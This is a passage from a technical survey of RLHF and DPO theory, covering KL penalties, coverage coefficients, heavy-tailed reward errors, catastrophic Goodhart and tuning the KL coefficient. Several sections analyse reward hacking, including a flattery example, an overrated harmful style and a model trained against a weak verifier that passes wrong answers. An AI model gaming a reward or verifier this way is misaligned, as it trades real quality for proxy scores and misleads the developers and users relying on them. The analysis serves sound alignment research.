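In the table, DPO works on the four-response problem for a fairly wide range of $\beta$ around 0.15, although Huang and colleagues present the problem as one where no $\beta$ works. With $\beta=1/\log n$, the shortfall from always giving $y_0$ is about $1/\sqrt n$, the same order they prove for $\chi$PO. Their stronger claim rests on a harder problem in Proposition A.1 of the appendix.

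This problem has two equally likely prompts with the same reference probabilities as before. One prompt is the four-response problem. On the other, the easy prompt, $y_0$ has a small reward $\zeta=\log2/(2\log n)$ and every other response has reward 0. Both candidate reward functions agree on the easy prompt, so the learner has no uncertainty about the rewards there. The comparator always responds with $y_0$, and its coverage coefficient is only 2.

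A single $\beta$ has to serve both prompts. If it is below $1/(2\log n)$, the policy gives $y_2$ too often on the four-response prompt and loses at least 1/16 overall. If it is above $1/(2\log n)$, the penalty is too strong for the small reward on the easy prompt. The policy gives $y_0$ there with probability

$$\frac{e^{\zeta/\beta}}{e^{\zeta/\beta}+1}\le\frac23,$$

because $\zeta/\beta$ is at most $\log2$. That costs at least $\zeta/3$ on half of all prompts, or $\log2/(12\log n)$ overall.

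A loss of order $1/\log n$ shrinks slowly, since halving it requires squaring the number of comparisons, $n$. When the wrong reward function is selected, the KL-regularized policy with the best possible $\beta$ falls short of the comparator by about 0.025 at $n=1{,}000$ and 0.006 at $n=1{,}000{,}000$. The mixed $\chi^2$ penalty with $\beta=1/\sqrt n$ reduces these shortfalls to about 0.010 and 0.00006.

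The proposition limits the rate but does not show that hacking is unavoidable. With $\beta$ near $1/\log n$, the KL-regularized policy still earns more than the reference policy on both prompts. The problem also changes with $n$, because the small reward shrinks as the dataset grows. For any fixed reward on the easy prompt, a developer with enough data could lower $\beta$ until the policy obtains that reward.

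DPO with the imitation term also fails on this construction. The reference policy gives $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often, so the term does not break the tie between the two reward functions. The adversarial method of Liu, Lu and colleagues would not fail here, because it chooses the reward function after the policy and would choose one that makes $y_2$ worthless if the policy relied on $y_2$. The practical version chooses the reward function first. The two orders give the same answer if the class of reward functions is convex, meaning it contains every average of its members. A class with two members is not convex, and a class of neural networks generally isn't either.

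### Guaranteeing an improvement from a correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng replace the assumption about data with one about correlation. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's responses. Measure the learned policy's gain in proxy reward in standard deviations of the proxy under the reference policy, and call it $p$. With $\sigma$ for the standard deviation of the true reward, their Theorem 1 reads, for single responses,

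$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\ge\sigma\left[\rho\,p-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\,\sqrt{C^\pi-1-p^2}\right].$$

The true reward splits into a part proportional to the proxy and a remainder uncorrelated with the proxy. In the worst case, the change in true reward is the policy's gain on the proportional part minus the most it could lose on the remainder. The same Cauchy–Schwarz argument as in the transfer lemma gives this maximum loss. Liu, Sun and Zheng train a policy to maximize this worst case.

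Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a simpler objective, which amounts to $p-\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\sqrt{C^\pi-1}$ in these units. Squaring both sides of each positivity condition shows that, for a policy with a positive proxy gain, this objective is positive exactly when the bound above is. The two methods therefore certify the same policies as improvements over the reference policy, but can rank those policies differently.

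In the four-response problem, the wrong reward function has a correlation of 0.992 with the true one, because they differ only on responses that make up 0.1% of the reference policy's output. For the KL-regularized policy at $\beta=0.15$, the theorem guarantees an improvement of at least 0.209, and the actual improvement is 0.220. At $\beta=0.05$, the coverage coefficient is about 1,830 and the bound is $-0.62$, so the theorem does not guarantee an improvement, and the policy actually loses 0.23.

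The bound holds whatever caused the proxy's errors, as long as the policy only gives responses that the reference policy can produce. But using it requires a value for $\rho$, which a developer cannot calculate without the true reward.

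## What if the reward model's errors do not shrink with data?

All the guarantees so far measure success by $r^*$, which includes any mistake that labelers make consistently. More comparisons only make the reward model reproduce such a mistake more precisely. The utility, $u$, is the quantity that the developer cares about.

### Mistakes that more data preserve

Suppose the reference policy gives an accurate answer 50% of the time, a plainly wrong answer 45%, and a wrong but flattering answer 5%. The accurate answer has utility 1 and the other two have utility 0. The labelers like flattery, so their choices fit $r^*=1$ for the accurate answer, 0 for the plainly wrong one and 2 for the flattering one. With unlimited data, $\hat r=r^*$, so the learned policy is exactly $\pi^*_\beta$.

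| Policy | Utility | True expected reward, $J$ | Regularized gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 0.60 | above 0 |
| $\pi^*_\beta$ at $\beta=1$ | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0 |
| $\pi^*_\beta$ at $\beta=0.5$ | 0.54 | 1.33 | 0 |
| $\pi^*_\beta$ at $\beta=0.2$ | 0.06 | 1.94 | 0 |

Switching to the true-reward gap doesn't help. The best policy under $r^*$ always flatters, so the policy at $\beta=0.2$ has the smallest true-reward gap in the table and the lowest utility. The earlier proof that a small regularized gap excludes reward hacking still holds, but it only rules out a loss in $r^*$, which more than triples here.

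Errors also persist when the reward model cannot represent $r^*$, as can happen with a linear model on fixed features. Nika and colleagues study the case where even the best linear fit is some distance from $r^*$. Their bound for RLHF gains a constant term, while for DPO they can control the extra term through the choice of $\beta$. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) bounds RLHF's loss by the largest error in any reward difference. For the regularized gap, this follows from the inequality behind the slow rate:

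$$J_\beta(\pi^*_\beta)-J_\beta(\hat\pi)\le\max_{y,y'}\Big[\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)-\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\Big].$$

If $\hat r$ is within $\epsilon$ of $r^*$ on every response, the regularized gap is at most $2\epsilon$. The same argument works with $u$ in place of $r^*$, so an error that is small on every response does limited harm, whatever its cause. But training a reward model reduces its average error, which can be small even when the error on some response is large.

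### Low average error, high regret

Lukas's *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* summarizes a paper on this problem for the machine-learning conference ICML 2025. The paper calls a data distribution safe if every reward model with a low enough average error on it leads to a policy with low regret. Regret is the normalized gap in true reward between that policy and the best one.

If the data distribution gives every response some probability, a small enough average error makes the distribution safe, with or without regularization (Theorems 3.1 and 4.1). However, the error that the paper's guarantee allows without regularization depends on the probability of the rarest case in the data, which is tiny for a language model.

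The negative results start from a fixed error level. Theorem 4.2 shows that, for regularized training in general, if a worst-possible policy relies on responses that are rare enough in the data, some reward model has a low average error and still produces a high-regret policy. Theorem 6.1 proves the same for RLHF with a KL penalty and comparisons drawn from the reference policy, provided each prompt has at least one response that is both bad and sufficiently unlikely under that policy.

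A short calculation shows how little error this takes. Let one response have true reward 0 and a one-in-a-million chance under the reference policy, and let every other response have true reward 1. The reward model is right about all of them except the bad one, which it scores at 3. Its average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.000003. At $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the bad response under the learned policy are about

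$$10^{-6}\times e^{(3-1)/0.1}\approx 485,$$

so the policy gives it 99.8% of the time. More comparisons would eventually expose this particular mistake, but a reward model with a permanent average error of a few millionths could keep it.

Lukas illustrates the condition with a chatbot that has learned to refuse dangerous requests. A harmful answer with a cat emoji in place of every space would hardly ever appear in the training data, so the reward model could overrate it with almost no increase in average error. There are many such styles, and if enough bad policies have no responses in common with one another, no data distribution can cover them all (Corollary 3.4).

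These are worst-case results. A single bad reward model is enough to make a distribution unsafe, even if training would almost never produce that model. The theorems therefore show that low average error cannot guarantee low regret, but they don't estimate how often the failure occurs.

### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

In the calculation above, the learned policy has a KL divergence of about 13.8 from the reference policy. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that keeping this divergence small may not prevent such failures if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

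They write the estimated reward as $\hat r=u+\xi$, where $\xi$ is the error, and look at how often the reference policy's responses get extreme scores. A distribution is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{s\to\infty}e^{ts}\,\Pr(\hat r>s)=\infty\qquad\text{for every }t>0,$$

which means that the probability of a score above $s$ falls more slowly than any exponential. Power laws are heavy-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

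Theorem 1 states that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and for any $M$ and $\epsilon>0$, there is another distribution with mean above $M$ and KL divergence below $\epsilon$ from the first. To construct it, choose a high threshold $t$ and raise the probability of scores above $t$ to $c/t$. Keep the relative probabilities the same on each side of the threshold. Scores above $t$ now add at least $c$ to the mean, while the divergence is roughly

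$$\frac ct\,\log\frac{c/t}{\Pr(\hat r>t)}.$$

With a heavy tail, $\log(1/\Pr(\hat r>t))$ grows more slowly than $t$, so the divergence goes to zero as $t$ increases. With an exponential tail $e^{-t}$, the divergence approaches $c$, and with a normal tail it grows.

If the reference policy's scores follow the power law $\Pr(\hat r>s)=s^{-3}$ for $s\ge1$, their mean is 1.5. Setting $c=10$ gives the policies in the table below, where the last column is the coverage coefficient from the previous section.

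| Threshold $t$ | Chance of exceeding $t$, before and after | Mean score after | KL divergence | $C^\pi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10^3$ | $10^{-9}\to10^{-2}$ | 16.5 | 0.15 | $10^5$ |
| $10^5$ | $10^{-15}\to10^{-4}$ | 16.5 | 0.0024 | $10^7$ |
| $10^7$ | $10^{-21}\to10^{-6}$ | 16.5 | 0.00003 | $10^9$ |

The policy in the second row behaves like the reference policy on all but one response in 10,000. If utility lies between 0 and 1, mean utility can change by at most 0.0001, although the mean score has risen elevenfold. The KL penalty at $\beta=0.1$ is 0.00024.

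Theorem 3 extends the construction to language models. Generating text only appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so token probabilities can be chosen to produce any distribution over responses. Kwa and colleagues conclude that if utility is light-tailed and the estimated reward is heavy-tailed, the estimated reward can go to infinity while utility approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, although utility need not collapse in this limit. If utility has a heavy tail of terrible outcomes, even a tiny divergence from the reference policy can be very harmful.

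When $\hat r$ is heavy-tailed, the normalizing sum in the formula for the regularized optimum, $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]$, is infinite for every $\beta$. The training objective then has no maximum, however large $\beta$ is.

The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think the reward and the divergence would more likely both grow without limit, in which case utility might rise too. They are more pessimistic about a hard cap on the divergence. Suppose a model can adjust the quality of its normal answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how extreme those exploits are. Once the reward from exploits is large, the model raises its average score more by giving up quality to make them more extreme than by exploiting less often.

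### When errors have light tails

With a light tail, a small divergence does limit how much the mean can change. The identity for the regularized optimum gives, for any function $f$ of the response,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f]\le\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[e^{f/\beta}\big],$$

and the last term is finite for large enough $\beta$ if $f$ is light-tailed. Theorem 2 of Kwa and colleagues adds that the change in the mean goes to zero with the divergence. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, gives a rate. If the reward's tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the gain is at most $\sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

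Limiting the change in reward doesn't ensure that utility improves. To guarantee improvement, Kwa and colleagues make the strong assumption that the error is independent of utility, as well as light-tailed. Theorem 4 then states that the regularized optimum's utility grows without bound as $\beta$ falls to zero, provided utility has no upper limit. The weight $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ is the product of $e^{u/\beta}$ and $e^{\xi/\beta}$, and because the error is independent of utility, the second factor doesn't affect the distribution of utility. The policy therefore achieves the same utility as one trained on a perfect reward model with the same $\beta$.

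Real errors probably depend on utility, and Kwa and colleagues suggest that this dependence explains why experiments find overoptimization even with light-tailed reward models. In one of their examples, utility is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when utility is between $-1$ and 1, and zero otherwise. Every extreme score therefore comes from a response of middling utility. Strong optimization leaves average utility no higher than 1, although 16% of the reference policy's responses exceed 1.

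Dependence is not always harmful. If utility and estimated reward are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$, the regularized optimum's gain in utility is exactly

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(u,\hat r)}{\beta}=\rho\,\sigma_u\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}},$$

where $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of utility under the reference policy. Any positive correlation is enough for improvement at every $\beta$. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, reach a similar conclusion for a different kind of optimization, which keeps only responses that score above a threshold. In their normal case, utility rises in proportion to the threshold if its variance exceeds the error's, even when the two are dependent.

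Optimization can reduce true utility when the reward model's error is heavy-tailed and depends on that utility. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where overoptimization is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful, and prove that the tail of the error determines which form occurs. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example of the strong form in which large errors tend to occur on responses with low utility. In a version where the error exceeds $s$ with probability $s^{-2}$, average utility is 1 before selection and about 0.0001 among responses that score above 100.

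### Do reward models have heavy tails?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat were roughly normally distributed, as were the Pythia-based model's scores for 30,000 random token sequences. The distribution of Starling's scores for random sequences was ambiguous.

Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring one was only 1.9 points above Llama's average, and its log-probability under Llama was about $-1{,}340$. A policy that produced it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.4 from Llama and raise the average score by about 0.02. A policy with the same divergence could instead produce only the top one in 600,000 of Llama's responses.

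This is evidence that the error was light-tailed too, although heavy tails in utility and error could in principle cancel, and the search covered only a tiny fraction of possible sequences. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) also reports that common open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. But when Zhang, Li and colleagues trained a policy to attack a newer reward model with nonsensical token sequences, the scores developed an upper tail heavier than a normal distribution's, despite a KL penalty.

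They propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large probability ratios more heavily. At order 2 it equals $\log C^\pi$, so it rises down the table above while the KL divergence falls. They prove that limiting the Rényi divergence also limits the gain in estimated reward when tails fall at least as fast as $e^{-s^\theta}$ for some $\theta>0$. For power laws with finite variance, the Cauchy–Schwarz argument from the previous section gives a similar limit.

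The statistical guarantees rule out catastrophic Goodhart by assuming that rewards are bounded, since Pinsker's inequality then limits how much a small divergence can change the average reward. Mroueh notes that this assumption is unrealistic for most reward models, because they compute scores with an unbounded linear layer. Developers can bound the scores by clipping them, but Kwa and colleagues warn that this may create a new error when the stakes really are heavy-tailed. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one. Bounding rewards also excludes only extreme scores, so it does not rule out the flattery example, where no reward exceeds 2.

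### A penalty on distance, not direction

The simplest bounded reward comes from a verifier, a program that accepts or rejects an answer, for instance by running code against tests. Some wrong answers pass, and *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studies what happens when training rewards them as if they were correct.

With rewards of 0 and 1, the regularized optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor. Suppose the reference policy gives correct answers 30% of the time, wrong answers that the reward model accepts 10% of the time, and rejected answers 60% of the time. At $\beta=0.5$, these rates become 62%, 21% and 17%, so correct answers and accepted errors both roughly double.

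Actual training can do worse, because an update that favors one response also changes the probabilities of others. Moya and colleagues gave a small language model a digit-replacement task with a verifier that checked only the last two digits. They first trained the model on equal shares of correct answers and wrong answers that the verifier accepted. An exact optimizer would have kept these shares about equal. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% of the answers were correct.

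Their analysis of the KL penalty assumes exact gradient ascent from the reference policy. The penalized objective never falls along the way, so the penalty can never exceed the gain in acceptance. If the verifier accepts a share $p_0$ of the reference policy's answers, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le\frac{1-p_0}{\beta}.$$

This penalty limits how far the policy moves, but the policy can move toward accepted errors as easily as toward correct answers. No other penalty computed only from the policy and the verifier's decisions can guarantee that the policy moves toward correct answers. If a second task swapped the accepted errors and the correct answers, the verifier's decisions would be the same and training would proceed identically. Any update that reduced errors in one task would therefore reduce correct answers in the other. Distinguishing the two tasks requires information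 beyond the policy and the verifier's decisions. When Moya and colleagues audited a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the updates, 95.2% of the model's answers were correct.

### When a small divergence caps bad responses

A KL bound does limit the total probability of any fixed set of bad responses. Let $q$ be the set's probability under the reference policy, $p$ its probability under the new policy, and $K$ the bound on the divergence. Moya and colleagues use Pinsker's inequality to get $p\le q+\sqrt{K/2}$. Grouping all responses into "bad" and "other" cannot increase the divergence, which gives a sharper condition:

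$$p\log\frac pq+(1-p)\log\frac{1-p}{1-q}\le K.$$

The table gives the largest $p$ that satisfies it.

| Bad responses under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ | $K=0.02$ | $K=0.5$ | $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 50% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 13% | 53% |
| 0.0001% | 0.29% | 5.1% | 26% |

The cap holds regardless of the reward model's errors, but it is low only when bad responses are rare under the reference policy and the divergence is small. Even the lowest cap in the table allows bad responses to become 2,900 times as common. Guaranteeing such a small divergence through the penalty alone also requires a very large $\beta$. If the verifier accepts 40% of the reference policy's answers, the bound of Moya and colleagues ensures $K\le0.02$ only when $\beta$ is at least 30. At $\beta=0.1$ the bound allows $K=6$, and a failure that occurs in one in a million of the reference policy's answers could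 then make up 48% of the trained policy's answers.

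## How should the KL coefficient be chosen?

A large $\beta$ keeps the policy near the reference policy, which limits the harm from errors in the reward model but also limits how much the policy can improve. If the reward model's errors shrink as the number of comparisons $n$ grows, the $\beta$ that best balances these effects should fall roughly as $1/\sqrt n$. But calculating that $\beta$ requires quantities that nobody can observe before training. In practice, developers choose $\beta$ by trial and error, and many recent recipes set it to zero.

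### Balancing bias against error

Let $D=\mathrm{KL}(\pi^c\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ be the comparator's divergence from the reference policy. The regularization bias is then at most $\beta D$. At the fast rate, the regularized gap is at most $C/(\beta n)$, where the constant $C$ reflects the size of the reward class and how well the data cover the relevant responses. Adding the two gives a bound on the true-reward gap:

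$$J(\pi^c)-J(\hat\pi)\le\beta D+\frac{C}{\beta n}.$$

The first term grows with $\beta$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$D-\frac{C}{\beta^2n}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad\beta=\sqrt{\frac{C}{Dn}}.$$

At this value, each term equals $\sqrt{CD/n}$, so the bound is $2\sqrt{CD/n}$. Both $\beta$ and the guaranteed gap shrink like $1/\sqrt n$, the slow rate.

Suppose the comparator always gives a response that has a 1% chance under the reference policy, so $D=\log100\approx4.6$, and take $C=10$ and $n=10{,}000$. The best $\beta$ is then 0.015, which gives a bound of 0.136. At $\beta=0.1$ the bound is 0.47, nearly all of it bias, and at $\beta=0.001$ it is 1.005, nearly all of it error. With a hundred times as much data, the best $\beta$ falls to 0.0015 and the bound to 0.0136. Choosing a $\beta$ that is wrong by a factor of two raises the bound by only 25%, but being wrong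 by a factor of ten makes it about five times as large.

At the best $\beta$, however, the fast-rate bound allows a regularized gap of 0.068. This is larger than $\beta$, and in that regime the slow rate gives a tighter bound, which is $\sqrt{C/n}=0.032$ with the same constant. The slow-rate bound does not depend on $\beta$, so only the bias term does, and the total is smallest when $\beta$ goes to zero.

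A pessimistic learner can use this approach because it deducts for uncertainty, which guards against overrated responses. A learner without pessimism gets that protection from the penalty, so its $C$ depends on $\beta$. In the fast rates of Wu and colleagues, $C$ contains the factor $e^{1/\beta}$. With $C=e^{1/\beta}$ and $D$ kept at 4.6, the best $\beta$ is about 0.115 for a million comparisons and 0.08 for a hundred million, and the bound falls only from 0.58 to 0.40. The $1/\sqrt n$ rule therefore applies only if weakening the penalty does not make coverage worse.

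### Why the regularized gap cannot set β

Choosing $\beta$ only to minimize the bound on the regularized gap, $C/(\beta n)$, would make $\beta$ infinite. The learned policy would then be the reference policy, and its regularized gap would be zero.

Changing $\beta$ changes the target, so regularized gaps at different values of $\beta$ are not comparable, and the policy with the larger gap can be far better. On the second section's prompt, a policy with a gap of 0.05 at $\beta=0.1$ gives the rare good response at least 82% of the time, while one with a gap of 0.005 at $\beta=1$ gives it less than 5% of the time.

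Hao and colleagues conclude that the regularization strength should reflect a trade-off between staying close to the reference policy and earning more reward. A developer can't use the regularized gap to choose that trade-off, because $\beta$ already sets how much reward offsets each unit of KL divergence. To compare models trained with different penalties, a developer has to score them all on one scale, such as true reward or $J_\beta$ at a single fixed $\beta$.

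### Tuning DPO and two-stage RLHF

Nika and colleagues carry out the balancing for linear rewards with $d_R$ features and log-linear policies with $d_P$ features. Their bounds on the true-reward gap against the best policy are, up to constants and logarithms,

$$\text{DPO: }\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{best}}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\frac{d_P}{\beta n},\qquad\text{RLHF: }\ \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^{\mathrm{best}}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}}.$$

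The $1/\beta$ in the DPO bound arises because DPO uses the comparisons to estimate $\beta$ times the policy's weights. The error in that estimate is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}$, so the error in the weights themselves is about $\sqrt{d_P/n}/\beta$. The regularized gap is $\beta$ times a KL divergence that grows with the square of the error in the weights, which makes the gap about $d_P/(\beta n)$.

Nika and colleagues recommend a $\beta$ of order $\sqrt{d_P/n}$ for DPO, where $d_P$ is the number of features and $n$ is the number of comparisons. If the KL divergence is moderate, the whole bound is then of the same order. With 1,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, $\beta$ would be about 0.1. If there are more features than comparisons, which they describe as the usual case for language models, the recommended $\beta$ exceeds 1 and the bound exceeds the range of the reward.

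A small $\beta$ also slows training in their analysis. Their error bound for gradient descent on the DPO loss shrinks by a fraction $\beta/n$ at each step, so halving the bound takes about 700,000 steps when $n=10{,}000$ and $\beta=0.01$.

For RLHF, the second term does not depend on $\beta$, so nothing offsets the bias. Nika and colleagues remark that RLHF can effectively set $\beta=0$. The learned policy then always gives the response with the highest estimated reward.

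This difference lies partly in the proofs. Suppose DPO chooses among exactly the policies that the exponential formula produces from the reward functions available to RLHF. Huang and colleagues observe that DPO then amounts to fitting a reward model by maximum likelihood and returning its exponential policy. RLHF with perfect optimization does the same, so both return the same policy at a given $\beta$. But one proof uses the slow-rate argument and the other uses the fast-rate argument, and only the latter divides by $\beta$.

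The RLHF bound can do without a penalty because it puts the burden on coverage. The full version multiplies the error by

$$\Lambda_R=\frac{1}{\sqrt{s+\lambda}},$$

where $\lambda$ is a small positive constant and $s$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the data. In plain terms, $s$ measures how much the compared responses differ along the direction in which they differ least. If only one comparison in 10,000 has a difference along some direction, and that difference has length 1, then $s$ is at most 0.0001. With a negligible $\lambda$, $\Lambda_R$ is at least 100, and the bound needs at least 10,000 times as many comparisons as it would with $\Lambda_R=1$.

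The bound is vacuous if there is a direction along which no comparison differs. Then $s=0$ and $\Lambda_R=1/\sqrt\lambda$. The full bound has a term $\lambda F^2$ under its square root, where $F$ is the greatest allowed length of the reward weights, so the bound is at least $\sqrt{\lambda F^2}/\sqrt\lambda=F$. Since the features have length at most 1, a response can earn a reward of 1 only if $F\ge 1$. The bound is then at least as large as the range of the reward.

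Setting $\beta=0$ is therefore safe only if the comparisons cover every direction, which is similar to requiring all-policy coverage. In the four-response example, with one feature per response, the bound is about 2 or more, even though rewards lie between 0 and 1. Nika and colleagues acknowledge that regularized RLHF and DPO both still have this problem and that pessimism would reduce it. The DPO bound contains a similar constant for the policy features.

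They also tune $\beta$ to control DPO's extra error when no linear function reproduces the true reward. This extra error is at most of order $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi^*_\beta)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the best log-linear policy under the regularized objective. If the KL divergence stays bounded, setting $\beta$ near $1/\sqrt n$ makes the extra error go to zero as the sample size $n$ grows.

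The condition is stronger than it looks. By the identity from the first section, $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\Vert\pi^*_\beta)$ equals the regularized gap of $\pi_\theta$. As $\beta$ falls to zero, this gap approaches the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the best log-linear policy. Unless log-linear policies can come arbitrarily close to the best possible policy, the divergence grows like $1/\beta$ and the extra error remains.

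### The three-term bound of χPO

For $\chi$PO, which adds a $\chi^2$ penalty to the KL penalty, Huang and colleagues prove a bound that separates the costs more clearly. Let $R$ be the greatest possible reward, $V\ge R$ the allowed range of the rewards that the policies imply, $|\Pi|$ the number of policies in the class and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. With

$$s_n=Ve^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

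their bound is, up to a constant factor,

$$J(\pi^c)-J(\hat\pi)\lesssim s_n\sqrt{C^{\pi^c}}+\beta\,C^{\pi^c}+\frac{s_n^2}{\beta}.$$

The first term is the reward model's error on the comparator's responses, which follows from the transfer lemma. The second is the bias, because the penalty counts against the comparator too. The third is the most that overrated responses can cost. The reward model can overestimate the learned policy by about $s_n\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, but the penalty subtracts about $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$. With $z=\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}}$, the difference is

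$$s_nz-\beta z^2\le\frac{s_n^2}{4\beta}.$$

The limit holds for every $z$, so the bound does not require the data to cover the learned policy. This step fails for the KL divergence, because it can be tiny even when $C^{\hat\pi}$ is huge.

If the comparator's coverage coefficient is known, the best choice is $\beta=s_n/\sqrt{C^{\pi^c}}$. All three terms are then equal and the bound is $3s_n\sqrt{C^{\pi^c}}$. Without that knowledge, Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ in proportion to $s_n$, and the bound grows with $C^{\pi^c}$ instead of its square root. The table compares the two bounds for $s_n=0.01$, leaving out the constant factor.

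| Comparator's coverage coefficient | Best $\beta$ | Bound at best $\beta$ | Bound at $\beta=s_n=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.0032 | 0.095 | 0.142 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.30 | 1.11 |

The loss from not tuning the KL coefficient is small for well-covered comparators, but for a comparator with a coverage coefficient of 100, the untuned bound exceeds the full range of a reward between 0 and 1.

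Huang and colleagues also prove that some single $\beta$ achieves the better rate against every comparator. When $\beta$ is tuned to a comparator $\pi$, the learned policy's true reward is guaranteed to be at least about $J(\pi)-3s_n\sqrt{C^\pi}$. Tuning $\beta$ to the comparator with the highest guarantee therefore satisfies the guarantees for all the others. However, they write in a footnote that it is unclear how to select this $\beta$ from data, because it depends on unknown coverage coefficients and unknown values of $J$. New human ratings of several trained policies would give estimates of $J$, but the offline setting does not allow new ratings.

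The weight on the KL part of their penalty hardly matters. They obtain the same guarantee with a KL coefficient of $\gamma\beta$ for any $0 < \gamma \le 1$. The KL term only keeps every response's probability above zero, which the DPO-style formula needs.

### From a penalty to a budget

A developer can limit how far the policy moves from the reference policy instead of choosing a penalty. Given a KL budget $K$, the developer maximizes $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]$ over policies with $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\le K$. Zhang and colleagues describe RLHF this way, applying the budget to each prompt separately.

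Lagrangian duality converts the budget into a penalty by putting a price $\beta$ on divergence above $K$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]-\beta\big(\mathrm{KL}(\pi\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-K\big).$$

For a fixed $\beta$, the term $\beta K$ is the same for every policy, so the maximizer is the familiar exponential policy $\pi_{\hat r,\beta}$. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) gives this step in a short proof. The maximum value is $g(\beta)=\beta\log Z+\beta K$, with $Z=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]$, and its derivative is

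$$g'(\beta)=K-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\hat r,\beta}\Vert\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

The right $\beta$ minimizes $g$, so at that value the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy equals the budget $K$. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) makes the same argument for an adversary that chooses difficult environments within a KL budget. The argument requires some policy whose divergence is strictly below the budget, and here the reference policy qualifies whenever $K>0$.

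If the KL budget $K$ is at least the divergence of a policy that always gives a response with the highest estimated reward, the budget has no effect and $\beta=0$. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves the same pattern for a limit on how far the mix of perspectives in a model's answers may drift from a target mix. Each tolerance below a threshold has a matching penalty, and above it no penalty is necessary.

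The budget that corresponds to a given $\beta$ depends on $\hat r$. In the first section's example, where the better response has a 10% chance under the reference policy, the optimal policy at $\beta=0.5$ has a divergence of 0.41. Doubling every reward score leaves the ranking of responses unchanged but raises the divergence at the same $\beta$ to 1.58.

The budget for a given $\beta$ also varies across prompts. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta=0.1$. The optimal policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.69 on a prompt that the reference solves half the time, and 4.6 on one that it solves 1% of the time. A single $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move farther from the reference on prompts where it can gain more reward. Setting a budget for each prompt would require a different $\beta$ for each one.

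Early RLHF used a budget. Lambert, in *Lecture 10*, of a course on RLHF, describes the controller that Ziegler and colleagues used in 2019. They chose a target divergence and adjusted $\beta$ after each batch:

$$e=\mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL}-K}{K},\,-0.2,\,0.2\right),\qquad\beta\leftarrow\beta\,(1+0.1\,e).$$

To reduce $g$, $\beta$ rises when the policy has moved too far and falls when it can move further. Each adjustment changes $\beta$ by at most 2%, so doubling it takes at least about 35 batches. Lambert notes that runs with different random seeds end at the same divergence, which makes them easier to compare.

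Most developers have since returned to a small fixed $\beta$ or dropped the penalty. *ReNCE* (2026) is an exception. It starts at $\beta=0.001$ and targets a divergence of 0.01, but measured from a recent version of the policy, not the original reference policy.

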